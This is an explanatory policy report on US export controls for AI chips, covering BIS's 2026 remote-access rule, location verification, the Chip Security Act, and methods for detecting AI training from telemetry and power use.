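BIS also told companies that some of these arrangements had already been illegal. Since October 2023, section 744.23 of the EAR has required a licence to ship advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Most of the industry thought this covered only shipments to such a company. In the introduction to the November rule, BIS wrote that the control also applies where the company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or was the "exclusive or primary" remote user, which BIS defined as using more than half of a datacenter's computing power. It said the control "is not, and has never been limited" to cases where the company itself receives or uses the chips. BIS advised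 anyone who had broken the requirement to disclose it voluntarily.

The older control depends on the share of a datacenter's computing power that a company uses, and the new one on the amount, so they cover different datacenters. If a Chinese company rents 60 of the 100 H100s in a small datacenter, it is the primary user, so the older control applies, but its TPP of about 950,000 is far below the new control's threshold of 12 million. If it rents 1,000 of the 10,000 H100s in a large datacenter, it uses only 10 per cent, but its TPP of 15.8 million is above the threshold. On BIS's reading, the Taiwanese server maker in the earlier example would already have needed a licence in 2025 if it knew that the Shenzhen laboratory would rent all 100 servers.

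The ordinary meaning of "for" supports BIS's reading, because someone can buy a thing "for" a person who never takes possession of it. Without that reading, a Chinese company could order and pay for a whole datacenter in Malaysia without any licence. The argument is stronger for purchases than for renting, since a hotel does not usually buy its beds "for" the guest who books most of them. The 2023 wording also contains no percentage, so a supplier had no way to know that the threshold was 50 per cent.

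BIS's earlier statements also count against it. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS issued an advisory opinion in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that in May 2025 BIS called the training of models for Chinese companies in foreign datacenters a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence uses. If BIS already believed that such a datacenter's main tenant triggered a licence requirement, it is odd that it warned only about how the models might be used. BIS could answer that the opinions concerned the cloud service, not the shipment of chips, and that the 2025 warning also covered tenants with less than half of a datacenter. That reading is possible, but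 few companies could have been expected to guess it.

Lawyers have mostly been sceptical of BIS's position. National Law Review calls it retroactive, Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable", and Katten recommends speaking to a lawyer before disclosing anything. A company that discloses an old rental contract may earn leniency, but it also helps BIS establish an interpretation that the company might have defeated in court.

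### Whether BIS had the authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gave BIS power over exports, reexports and transfers of items. Renting out a chip's computing power doesn't move the chip, and WilmerHale doubts that the act clearly covers every part of the rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to remote access, which suggests that it once thought it needed them. The House passed the bill but the Senate has not, and supporters will have to reintroduce it if it hasn't become law when a new Congress meets in January 2027.

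The rule's defenders can argue that BIS has not regulated a service. It requires a licence to ship or transfer chips, and it has long considered how buyers will use goods when deciding which shipments need one. This defence works well for a new sale to a datacenter with large Chinese customers. It is weaker when an operator takes on a Chinese tenant for chips it has owned for two years, because BIS must then call the new rental contract a transfer of the chips.

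The defence is weakest for services that were already running when the rule appeared. An operator that served the same Chinese company on 18 and 20 November shipped nothing in between and did not change how its chips were used. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition a licence would lift here. BIS warned only that operators without a licence may "face future export restrictions", which suggests it expects to withhold new chips rather than prosecute. AnJie Broad thinks fines are also possible.

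The same legal basis does not cover chips in the United States, because nobody has exported them. Section 744.24 does not stop a Chinese company from renting any number of H100s in Virginia, though other rules might. The Remote Access Security Act would cover such rentals.

### Early views on enforcement

The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). WilmerHale takes this unusual attribution as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. BIS will still have to enforce it, and had about a dozen officers abroad in 2025. The rule depends more on contracts and computer logs than on serial numbers.

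Much of the daily checking may therefore fall to private companies. Katten advises datacenters to write audit and termination rights into their contracts, and Dechert advises lenders to ask about tenants before they finance a building and again whenever the tenants change. A bank that can call in a loan may get better answers than an inspector on a single visit. But the bank mainly wants to protect its money, and a large Chinese tenant that pays on time helps the borrower repay the loan as long as BIS doesn't find out.

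The customer knows most about how the chips are used but faces the least risk of punishment under the rule. AnJie Broad explains that buying computing power abroad does not in itself break the EAR, although a customer that gives false information or helps others evade a licence may be liable. BIS would also find it much harder to punish a customer in Shenzhen, perhaps through the Entity List, than to punish the operator or the supplier.

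BIS appears to have published no guidance on these questions by early December 2026. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the limit and the method of adding up linked sites before the comment period closes on 19 January 2027. The deadline for existing datacenters to have their licences is four weeks later.

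## Tracking where chips are after sale

The November 2026 rule requires suppliers to ask who uses a datacenter's computing power. The answer is of little use if the chips have already been moved elsewhere, and BIS has few ways to detect this. Its few officers abroad can visit only a small share of the sites. Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to check where their AI chips are after sale. The act's supporters expect software to do much of the checking.

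### Inspections, attestations and registers

A visit gives strong evidence of where the chips are that day if the inspector reads the identity of each chip. The auditors in the Super Micro case apparently read only the labels. Even after a thorough visit, the owner can move the machines the next day.

The owner can also show the hall over video or post chips to an inspector. Both cost less than sending an inspector to Johor, but the owner decides where the camera points and which chips go in the parcel. Avellar compares visits, video and electronic checks in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* and points out that none gives much view of chips in transit or in warehouses. This gap is serious because the Super Micro servers were allegedly diverted at a logistics firm. American authorities have hidden trackers in some shipments, but only those already under investigation, as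 OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* reported in August 2025. A tracker in the packaging also stops being useful once somebody repacks the servers.

An attestation is a signed statement that a company can account for all its chips. Like the end-user certifications that sellers already collect, it depends on the honesty of whoever signs it. It is more credible from a company that owns the chips, runs the building and has a lot to lose in the United States than from a new reseller.

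A register records who owns each chip and where it should be. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) proposed that BIS require a notice whenever anyone exports, reexports or resells a controlled AI chip. BIS now gets monthly reports on some sales to five countries and little information about what happens to the chips afterward.

Malaysia has a partial check of this kind. In July 2025 its trade ministry announced that anyone who exports American AI chips from Malaysia, or ships them through it, needs a permit, and that companies must give 30 days' notice. The permit covers departures, so the ministry depends on visits to learn what is inside a datacenter. A smuggler can also lie on the form. On 1 October 2026 American authorities arrested a man accused of sending GPU servers worth more than $300 million to China using paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's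 *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026).

A register makes other evidence of a chip's location more useful, though it cannot locate the chip itself. If an H100 turns up in Shenzhen, BIS can look up its serial number and find the last company recorded as responsible for it.

### How a ping-based check works

El Español likens the newer idea to Apple's Find My, which shows people where they left their phones. The comparison flatters the technology. A phone can use satellite signals, but these rarely reach a chip inside a metal rack in a large building, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The leading alternative uses the time a message takes to travel:

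1. A company or agency sets up trusted servers, called landmarks, at known addresses.
2. A landmark sends the chip a challenge, which is a long random number, and starts a timer.
3. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has and sends back the result.
4. The landmark stops the timer and uses a matching public key to confirm that this chip signed this number.
5. The landmark converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

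The random number stops an owner from recording an answer in advance. The signature stops another machine from answering for the chip, as long as the key has stayed secret.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The message goes there and back, so the distance is at most half of what light could cover in the measured time:

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

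If the signal travels through optical fibre, a round trip of 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Radio signals travel about 50% faster through air, so a cautious regulator worried about a radio link would allow 1,500 kilometres.

A chip's owner can delay its reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. A quick reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is near the landmark, while a slow one may mean that the chip is far away or that the network is congested.

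The maximum allowed reply time depends on the landmark's distance from China. The distances below are approximate and are measured to the nearest point of Hainan or the mainland.

| Landmark | Distance to China | Round trip that rules out China |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2,000 km | Under 20 ms |
| Bangkok | 830 km | Under 8.3 ms |
| Taipei | 180 km | Under 1.8 ms |

A chip in Johor, just across the water from Singapore, would normally respond to a landmark in Singapore within a few milliseconds and pass easily. A chip elsewhere in Taiwan could miss the 1.8-millisecond limit without having moved, because cables rarely run straight and every switch adds delay. Operators can improve the result by adding landmarks, since a chip within 300 kilometres of one and 400 kilometres of another must be where the two circles overlap. Researchers who located ordinary computers this way in 2022 were typically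 off by less than 100 kilometres, which is accurate enough for Singapore but rather poor for the Taiwan Strait.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, estimated that a landmark network would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It judged the method less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake, and recommended combining it with a chip register. Chip makers would probably not need to change their hardware, since AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes adding the function by updating the firmware, the basic software stored on the chip.

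### Silent chips, old chips and stolen keys

A chip can respond to a location check only if it is switched on and connected. It may be in a box, broken, awaiting repair or running in a datacenter that its owner keeps off the internet for security, so a missing response does not mean that someone smuggled it.

Missing answers can still be useful. Suppose that a maker tracks a million chips, that smugglers have taken 5,000 of them, and that none of those 5,000 answers. Suppose also that 1 per cent of the other chips are silent in a given month for innocent reasons:

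995,000 × 0.01 = 9,950 innocent silent chips

5,000 ÷ (5,000 + 9,950) ≈ 33 per cent

About a third of the silent chips would be smuggled, compared with 0.5 per cent of all chips. An investigator's odds should be better than that in practice, because whole servers tend to disappear together while faults are scattered. But somebody would still have to look into nearly 15,000 cases, and the one-third figure depends heavily on the assumption that 1 per cent of legitimate chips are silent. If 10 per cent were, only about 5 per cent of the silent chips would be smuggled.

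CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's replies to the bill's critics, recommends visits to datacenters that stay offline. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another method, in which chips regularly confirm they are still next to the same neighbours, so that a server cannot lose a part unnoticed. This works without an outside connection but does not help if the owner moves all the chips together.

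Older chips are a larger problem. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, Nvidia built its location software for Blackwell chips such as the B200, which have stronger security functions, and in December 2025 was still exploring how to support its Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and Ampere chips (the A100). Even if the software works on those chips, a company that smuggled them has no reason to install it.

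The check also depends on the chip's key staying secret. Someone with the chip in a laboratory may be able to extract the key, and could then have a machine in a permitted country answer for a chip in China. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying a GPU by small physical differences between chips, which an owner cannot copy as easily as a key. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small tests. Stealing a key is probably not worth the trouble for a single card, but it might be for a server costing several hundred thousand dollars.

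Investigators can also guess a machine's location from its public IP address, without relying on the chip. In October 2026 the security firm Lava searched for GPU monitoring software that operators had left publicly accessible. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* reports that Lava found 4,724 Nvidia GPUs at addresses that appeared to be in China, including 32 of the powerful B300s. Lava warned that an address "is not definitive", because traffic from a machine elsewhere can pass through China. A smuggler could also easily route traffic from chips in China through Singapore to make them appear to be there.

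### How CSET compared the methods

The fullest comparison is *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), in which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET reviewed five groups of methods: visits, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and electronic location, which they divided into satellite positioning, network-based estimates and ping-based checks. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only visits and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The others all fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

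| Method | What it can show | Main weakness | Did it pass CSET's tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit by an inspector | Which chips were in a building that day | Expensive, and the chips can leave afterwards | Yes |
| Chips posted to an inspector | That the owner still has those chips | The owner controls the sample | No |
| Video inspection | What the camera sees | The owner controls the camera | No |
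| Inventory software | What the owner's system reports | The owner may alter the system | No |
| Satellite positioning | Position, where a signal gets through | Poor reception indoors, and open to false signals | No |
| Network address | A probable country | Traffic can take a detour | No |
| Ping-based check | Greatest distance from a landmark | Silent chips and stolen keys | Yes |

The team compared the two methods that passed by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating the cost and the number of diverted chips found in each. Visits did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario. This result therefore does not depend much on the values the team varied, such as costs or smuggling rates, but it could depend on an assumption common to all the scenarios. Nobody has yet tested the two methods against each other on real smugglers.

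CSET concluded that the best system would probably combine ping-based checks with a small number of visits. Feldgoise said the checks had "serious limitations". He expected them to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but thought it impossible to know how much smuggling they would deter. The team recommended that BIS at first accept any method that meets the four tests, but Congress has given companies more choice than that.

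### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, lead the Chip Security Act in the House. The first version, published by Huizenga's office (*Chip Security Act*, 2025), would have required location verification on every covered chip within 180 days of becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a milder version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding a longer version to the annual defence bill.

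The two 2026 texts require a "chip security mechanism" and let the Commerce Department decide which mechanisms qualify. Huizenga's June version lists periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site, periodic attestations, ping-based checks with a trusted landmark, and anything else the department thinks can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip. Only a company headquartered in the United States, its subsidiary, or another company the department trusts can give an attestation, and an American company must certify that it keeps control of the chips through repair and disposal.

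An American cloud company in Malaysia might therefore never have to send a ping. That is defensible because such a company is less likely than a new reseller to smuggle its own servers. But if the department accepts periodic audits from everyone else, the law could add little to what good sellers already do. The department may set different requirements for different regions and companies, so it could require pings only from riskier buyers.

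*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who disclaims any legal expertise, rightly points out that the bill calls its audits "periodic", and that an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can prepare the building. The Super Micro case suggests that some owners would. The bill does not bar the department from requiring surprise visits, but it does not oblige it to require them.

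Rehman also compares the deadlines in the committee's text with those of 2025. The table adds the June version.

| Provision | May 2025 | Committee text, March 2026 | Huizenga's text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic requirement | Location verification within 180 days | A choice of mechanisms within one year | A choice of mechanisms within one year, in line with an earlier report to Congress |
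| Reports to BIS of failed checks | Within 180 days | Compulsory, in a final rule within one year | Optional, in a final rule within one year |
| First review of better mechanisms | After one year | After two years | After two years |
| Better mechanisms | Compulsory if suitable | Optional, up to two years after the review | Optional, up to two years after the review |

If the president signed the bill in December 2026, exporters would have to comply with the basic requirement by December 2027, and better mechanisms might not follow until the end of 2030. The June text adds a report to Congress within 210 days and proposed rules within 270. The department could act before these deadlines.

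The change to failed checks matters because a ping-based check is useful mainly for identifying chips that do not answer. If exporters need not report those chips, BIS may never learn which they are. Both 2026 texts also allow, but do not require, the department to keep a record of where each chip is and who uses it. The June text lets the department waive any of the requirements, after 30 days' notice to Congress, if they unduly burden American competitiveness and other conditions hold.

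The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that BIS would need ten more employees and $12 million up to 2031 to carry out the bill. It expected the cost to companies that do not need a licence to be below $214 million a year, the level at which it must warn Congress of an expensive mandate. Neither figure includes what Nvidia would spend on software, or a datacenter on audits, to get a licence, because CBO does not count licence conditions as a mandate.

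The three chip bills before Congress, including this one, were due to go into the Senate's defence bill by July, according to Sen. Banks's office's *Tech* (2026). They gained support in November, after Democrats won control of Congress and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lost his post for 11 days over a scandal involving Megaspeed. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, backed the Senate's chip provisions, while the Trump administration had worked with lawmakers on the bills without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

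On 3 December Tim Scott, the last senator whose consent the bills needed, agreed to include them in the final defence package. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing people familiar with the talks, that the bills had undergone "minimal changes" and the final text could appear within days. Both houses must still pass the package and the president must sign it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

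### Whether the Act covers gaming cards

The June text covers products in 3A090, 4A090 and some related entries, except chips and products "not designed or marketed for use in a data center". It also requires the department to keep revising the definition so that tracking applies only to products designed or marketed for datacenters. Gaming cards would therefore not need a tracking mechanism, and the Act would use the same datacenter designation as the export rules, with the same uncertain cases.

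The phrase would also do more work than it does now. Under 3A090 it matters to a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more only because of exceptions such as NAC. Under the June text the designation would decide whether anyone has to keep track of the chip at all, however powerful it is:

| Card | TPP | Position under 3A090 | Needs a mechanism under the June text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4 (server) | 1,940 | 3A090.a | Yes |
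| RTX 4070 Ti (gaming) | 2,570 | Outside | No |
| RTX Pro 5500 (workstation) | Under 4,800 | Outside | No |
| RTX 5090 (gaming) | 6,700 | 3A090.a, NAC possible | No |
| H100 (server) | 15,832 | 3A090.a | Yes |

An exporter would have to track an L4 in Malaysia but not an RTX 5090 with more than three times its computing power, although sending either to China requires a licence or an exception. Lava's search suggests that this gap matters. Of the GPUs it found at Chinese addresses, 1,156 were RTX 4090s and 160 were RTX 4090Ds, together about 28 per cent. These cards were running software that operators use to monitor GPUs in servers. The search covered only carelessly configured machines, so the share is not an estimate for China as a whole, and some of the cards arrived before the controls.

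It makes sense to leave gaming cards out because makers sell them by the million to households. A rule that made home computers report to a landmark would be unpopular, and huge numbers of chips would not report. Congress drew the line by the maker's purpose, perhaps because the phrase was already in the rules. It could instead have used performance, or the number of cards in an order, which a seller can read off an invoice.

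Under a second, slightly different exclusion, the text does not direct the department to require mechanisms for products "not designed or marketed for artificial intelligence datacenter use". On that wording, a server chip sold for rendering films might also be exempt. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), which urged the committee to approve the bill, summarised a similar clause as excluding chips exported "for non-AI use cases". That sounds like a test of what the buyer does with the chip, which is much harder to apply than a test of what the maker intended.

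The Act would not replace the datacenter presumption. The June text exempts companies that only make chips to other firms' designs, so a foundry that must presume a Singaporean mining chip belongs in 3A090.a would not have to ensure that the chip is tracked. The law also would not cover chips already installed abroad unless someone reexports or transfers them. The hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers had probably taken to China by the end of 2025 would remain untracked.

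The final text may differ on any of these points, but if the bills changed little, it probably still excludes gaming cards.

### Whether tracking is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him otherwise. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), summarising his interview with MIT Technology Review, quotes their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." The representatives put nothing in writing, Nvidia did not comment, and Foster has an interest in the answer, so this is only moderate evidence.

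Nvidia's products are better evidence. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets datacenter operators monitor their GPUs. According to TRT World, an Nvidia official said that the software can estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The software uses the chip's "confidential computing" functions, which let a GPU prove its identity to an outsider. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reports that BIS will be able to use the results in its audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 datacenter GPUs and that Nvidia also plans to inspect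 sites after delivery.

So the basic check is feasible, at least on recent chips whose owners cooperate. The association's word "untested" is still partly fair for owners who don't. Nvidia has not explained how it will penalise customers that refuse, and a smuggler would more likely buy through a university or an ordinary reseller, which the new requirement does not seem to cover. Nvidia would also be checking its own customers, and Taiwanese prosecutors have accused one of its senior managers in a smuggling case, so BIS may want landmarks run by someone else.

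Nvidia had publicly played down the need for such tracking. After Lava's findings in October, a spokesperson said that the diversion in recent court cases was "less than one half of one percent" and called smuggling "a nonfactor". That figure covers only what prosecutors have found. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025.

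Others doubt the value of location data more than the technology for collecting it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argued in May 2025 that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would not show which. That is correct, and it applies equally to visits and serial numbers. This is a reason to check more than location, but a weak reason to ignore it, because an operator whose chips have gone to Shenzhen cannot give honest answers about its tenants.

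Security companies have lobbied for tracking chips. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) urged Congress to make location verification a core part of export controls, using pings for AI chips. GeoComply sells location checks and would gain from such a law, but it is easy to confirm its main point that other industries already verify location remotely.

### Back doors and Beijing

Nvidia's public slogan on the subject has been "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The worry is that any function that lets an outsider query a chip also gives attackers a way in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the proposal to the Clipper chip of 1993, which the National Security Agency developed to encrypt phone calls while letting the government decrypt them. Researchers soon found a flaw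 in the chip, and the government abandoned it.

The comparison with the Clipper chip holds only in part. The Clipper chip gave the government access to what people said, while a ping-based check gives a landmark the chip's identity and distance without needing to read the customer's data. But the code that answers the ping has to run on every covered chip, so a mistake in that code would be on all of them.

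CAIS Action Fund replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" back doors and kill switches, but the June text is weaker. Under that text, nothing in the section directs the department to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, such as a kill switch or geofencing (which would disable a chip outside an approved area), or one that requires physical changes to the hardware. This does not ban the department from requiring such mechanisms, and the next clauses preserve its other powers. Still, a court would probably be sceptical if the department used this law to order a kill switch.

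China's internet regulator has asked Nvidia whether location functions could serve as back doors into Chinese systems, and Nvidia denies that they could. The regulator also wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, which gives it another reason to raise the concern, but the concern has some basis. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans a stricter bill in 2027 under which advanced GPUs would need a licence to operate, verified before a chip could connect. Requiring American permission for a chip to connect would be close to what Beijing says it fears.

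Chinese objections have little effect on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell in China. They matter more for the H200, the most advanced chip BIS has been willing to license for China, because a tracked H200 would report to landmarks that American companies or agencies control. Nvidia told investors in November that it had stopped selling licensed H200s. The large Chinese orders are now for the RTX Pro 5500. As long as that card counts as a workstation product, neither the June text nor Nvidia's rule for neoclouds would require anyone in China to disclose its location.

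## Checking what a chip is used for

A datacenter in Frankfurt could hold two identical RTX 6000 Ada workstation cards, one rendering a film for a German studio and the other among 2,100 that a company in Shenzhen rents to train a language model. Those 2,100 cards have a combined TPP of about 12.2 million, so the operator needs a licence to supply them, which in this example it doesn't have.

A ping-based check would give the same result for both cards, and an inspector would find both serial numbers where the owner said they were. The maker designed and marketed both the same way. The cards differ only in the programs they run, the data they process, the way they draw power and the customer who pays for them.

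Legally, whether an operator needs a licence depends more on who the customer is than on what program it runs. The operator would still need one if the Shenzhen company used its 2,100 cards to render films, because BIS exempted only recommender systems. But BIS cannot tell whether a tenant qualifies for that exemption without knowing what the chips compute.

### What a cloud provider can measure

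A cloud provider already logs how many chips each customer uses, for how long, how they are connected, and how much power and network traffic they use. It needs most of this for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 proposed mechanisms and rates these logs as ready to use now. Their main limit is that each provider has records only of its own customers, so if a customer splits its work among several providers, none of them has a full record of it.

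The logs would probably be enough to tell the two Frankfurt customers apart. A studio can render each frame of a film on a different card, so its cards exchange little data. Cards that train one model together exchange data constantly and may run for weeks.

Researchers have automated this judgement with classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples. Ansari cites one that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when nobody was trying to hide it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to defeat their own classifier. It uses nine readings that Nvidia's GPUs report, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Their tests covered 1,404 jobs on nine GPU models, from a laptop gaming card to the B200. The jobs included training, running trained models, film-style rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

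The classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It works because training takes more energy. To run a model, a chip passes the data through it once. To train it, the chip must also work backwards to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the first pass. An operator can spread that work out or reduce it, but cannot avoid it.

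Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of methods for disguising training over five rounds, retraining the classifier after each. In the last round, the evader had a copy of the previous classifier, and the retrained version detected only 43 to 87 per cent of training disguised with methods that were not in its training data. On machines with several GPUs, it detected at least 99.6 per cent. This is encouraging because large models are trained on more than one GPU.

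False alarms are a problem in large datacenters. The classifier misclassified about 3 per cent of other work as training, so if 9,000 cards were doing permitted work, one 30-second reading of each card would wrongly flag about 275 of them. A provider could wait for several flagged readings in a row, but a program that resembles training in one reading will probably resemble it in the next.

The readings contain no code, data or model parameters, so customers give up little privacy. Customers would also find them hard to falsify when the provider controls the machine. But an operator that is hiding something could report false readings. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their method would then need tamper-resistant readings signed by the chip, and monitoring software that the operator cannot replace.

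The classifier sorts jobs into training, running models and other work. These categories are too coarse for the recommender exemption, because training a recommender would fall in the same category as training any other model.

### Measuring the electricity

An inspector who distrusts the operator can attach an instrument that the operator does not control. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples covering 17 language models and 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the program updated the model's parameters, because the chip waits on its memory during the update.

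Disguised training was hardest to detect when it consisted of small LoRA updates, which change few parameters, mixed into long stretches of ordinary model use. The disguises tested cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent, so even an operator who escaped detection would train more slowly.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method that needs no examples of cheating. The inspector first records the GPU's supply current while it does the operator's declared work, and later flags any current that looks different. In 23.4 hours of recordings from an H200, this method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of declared work, usually within a few seconds.

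The recordings of declared work are the weak point. Kimpson found that 90 seconds of training, slipped into about half an hour of the recordings used to set the alarm level, could make the monitor miss one form of hidden training completely. The monitor would then raise no false alarms that could warn the inspector. It also flagged every sample of a legitimate task that the inspectors had left out of the recordings. The monitor could suit a datacenter that runs a few declared services, but in an ordinary cloud every new customer's software might set it off.

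A single meter for the whole building would be much cheaper. When thousands of chips train one model, they compute together, then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found they could follow this rhythm with a meter that takes two readings a second. To hide it, an operator has to vary the amount of work in each step. In small experiments, varying the work enough took 93 to 267 per cent more computing power to get the same result.

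All the power data came from a simulation in which one job accounted for 90 per cent of the AI computing load. A Shenzhen company renting a tenth of the building would be harder to spot. Other machinery with a regular cycle can also trigger the detector.

| Study | What it measures | Tested on | Undisguised work | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The GPU's own readings | Nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% caught |
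| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one GPU | One H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% with an added test |
| Kimpson | Current, compared with declared work | One H200 | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% of samples caught |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power for a whole building | Simulation | At least 96% of training caught | At least 87% of runs caught within a day |

The percentages are not directly comparable because each team chose its own disguises. Rahman and Tajdari got their worst result with an operator that adjusts its methods to beat the monitor, a case Kimpson did not test.

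Unlike a building meter, a fast probe on each GPU can reveal a lot about a customer's business. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that researchers have used similar signals to reconstruct models' structure and parameters, and even users' text. A datacenter could reasonably object to a foreign government installing such probes. The method also needs physical access, and probably permanent on-site monitoring. The Shenzhen company's cards alone would need 2,100 probes.

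### Records that the chip signs

A chip could instead keep a record of its own work. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic version, in which a meter in the chip counts its activity and a protected part of the chip signs the count, much as a chip signs its reply to a ping. An inspector can then confirm that the count came from that chip and that nobody has changed it since.

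If the signed record shows that a card was busy for 20 hours on Tuesday but the operator's customer accounts cover only 14, the operator would have to explain the other six. The record would not identify the customer, so the inspector would still need the contracts. An operator could also hand over records from only some of its chips, so the inspector needs a register of all the chips the operator owns.

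Some of the parts already exist. According to Ansari, the H100 counts its arithmetic operations and its traffic with other chips, and carries secret keys that Nvidia builds in at the factory. But Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, not to resist an owner who wants to falsify them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, and another four years to get enough of them into use. If the work began in January 2027, the records would become widely useful between mid-2032 and 2035.

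More detailed certificates could show which program a chip ran and on what data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that developers have already built and published a limited version. These certificates are the best fit for the recommender exemption. A video company could show that its rented chips ran only a program that an auditor had examined and accepted as a recommender, without giving BIS the code. The auditor would still have to decide borderline cases and re-examine the program whenever the company changed it.

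Ansari notes that the H100's protected computing functions worked on one GPU at a time, though Nvidia planned to extend them to groups of GPUs in later chips. Researchers have repeatedly broken similar protections in Intel's processors. The customer also has to trust whoever controls the keys, which for a Chinese tenant would be an American company. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that governments could misuse such tools for surveillance.

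### Limits on linking chips

Regulators could also make chips bad at the work they want to prevent, which would not require knowing how each chip is used. Training a large model needs fast links between chips, while rendering separate frames hardly needs them, so slow links would hurt the Shenzhen company much more than the studio.

BIS's first rule on AI chips, in October 2022, relied partly on this difference, covering chips with total link speeds of 600 gigabytes a second or more. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes the A800 and H800, which Nvidia then made for China, as essentially the restricted chips with slower links. The Chinese company DeepSeek worked around the slower links by assigning 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to managing traffic between chips, according to the research group ICLE. BIS dropped link speed from the entry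 in October 2023, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

Later proposals are stricter. In a "fixed set", the maker authorises a group of chips to exchange data quickly only with one another. Ansari describes an idea, which grew out of a BIS request for comments, to limit traffic outside the group to less than 1 gigabyte a second, whereas an H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with its neighbours. O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap, under which each chip checks the identity of the chips it connects to and a regulator can raise or lower the number allowed. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes easing exports for chips with features such as fixed sets and usage meters.

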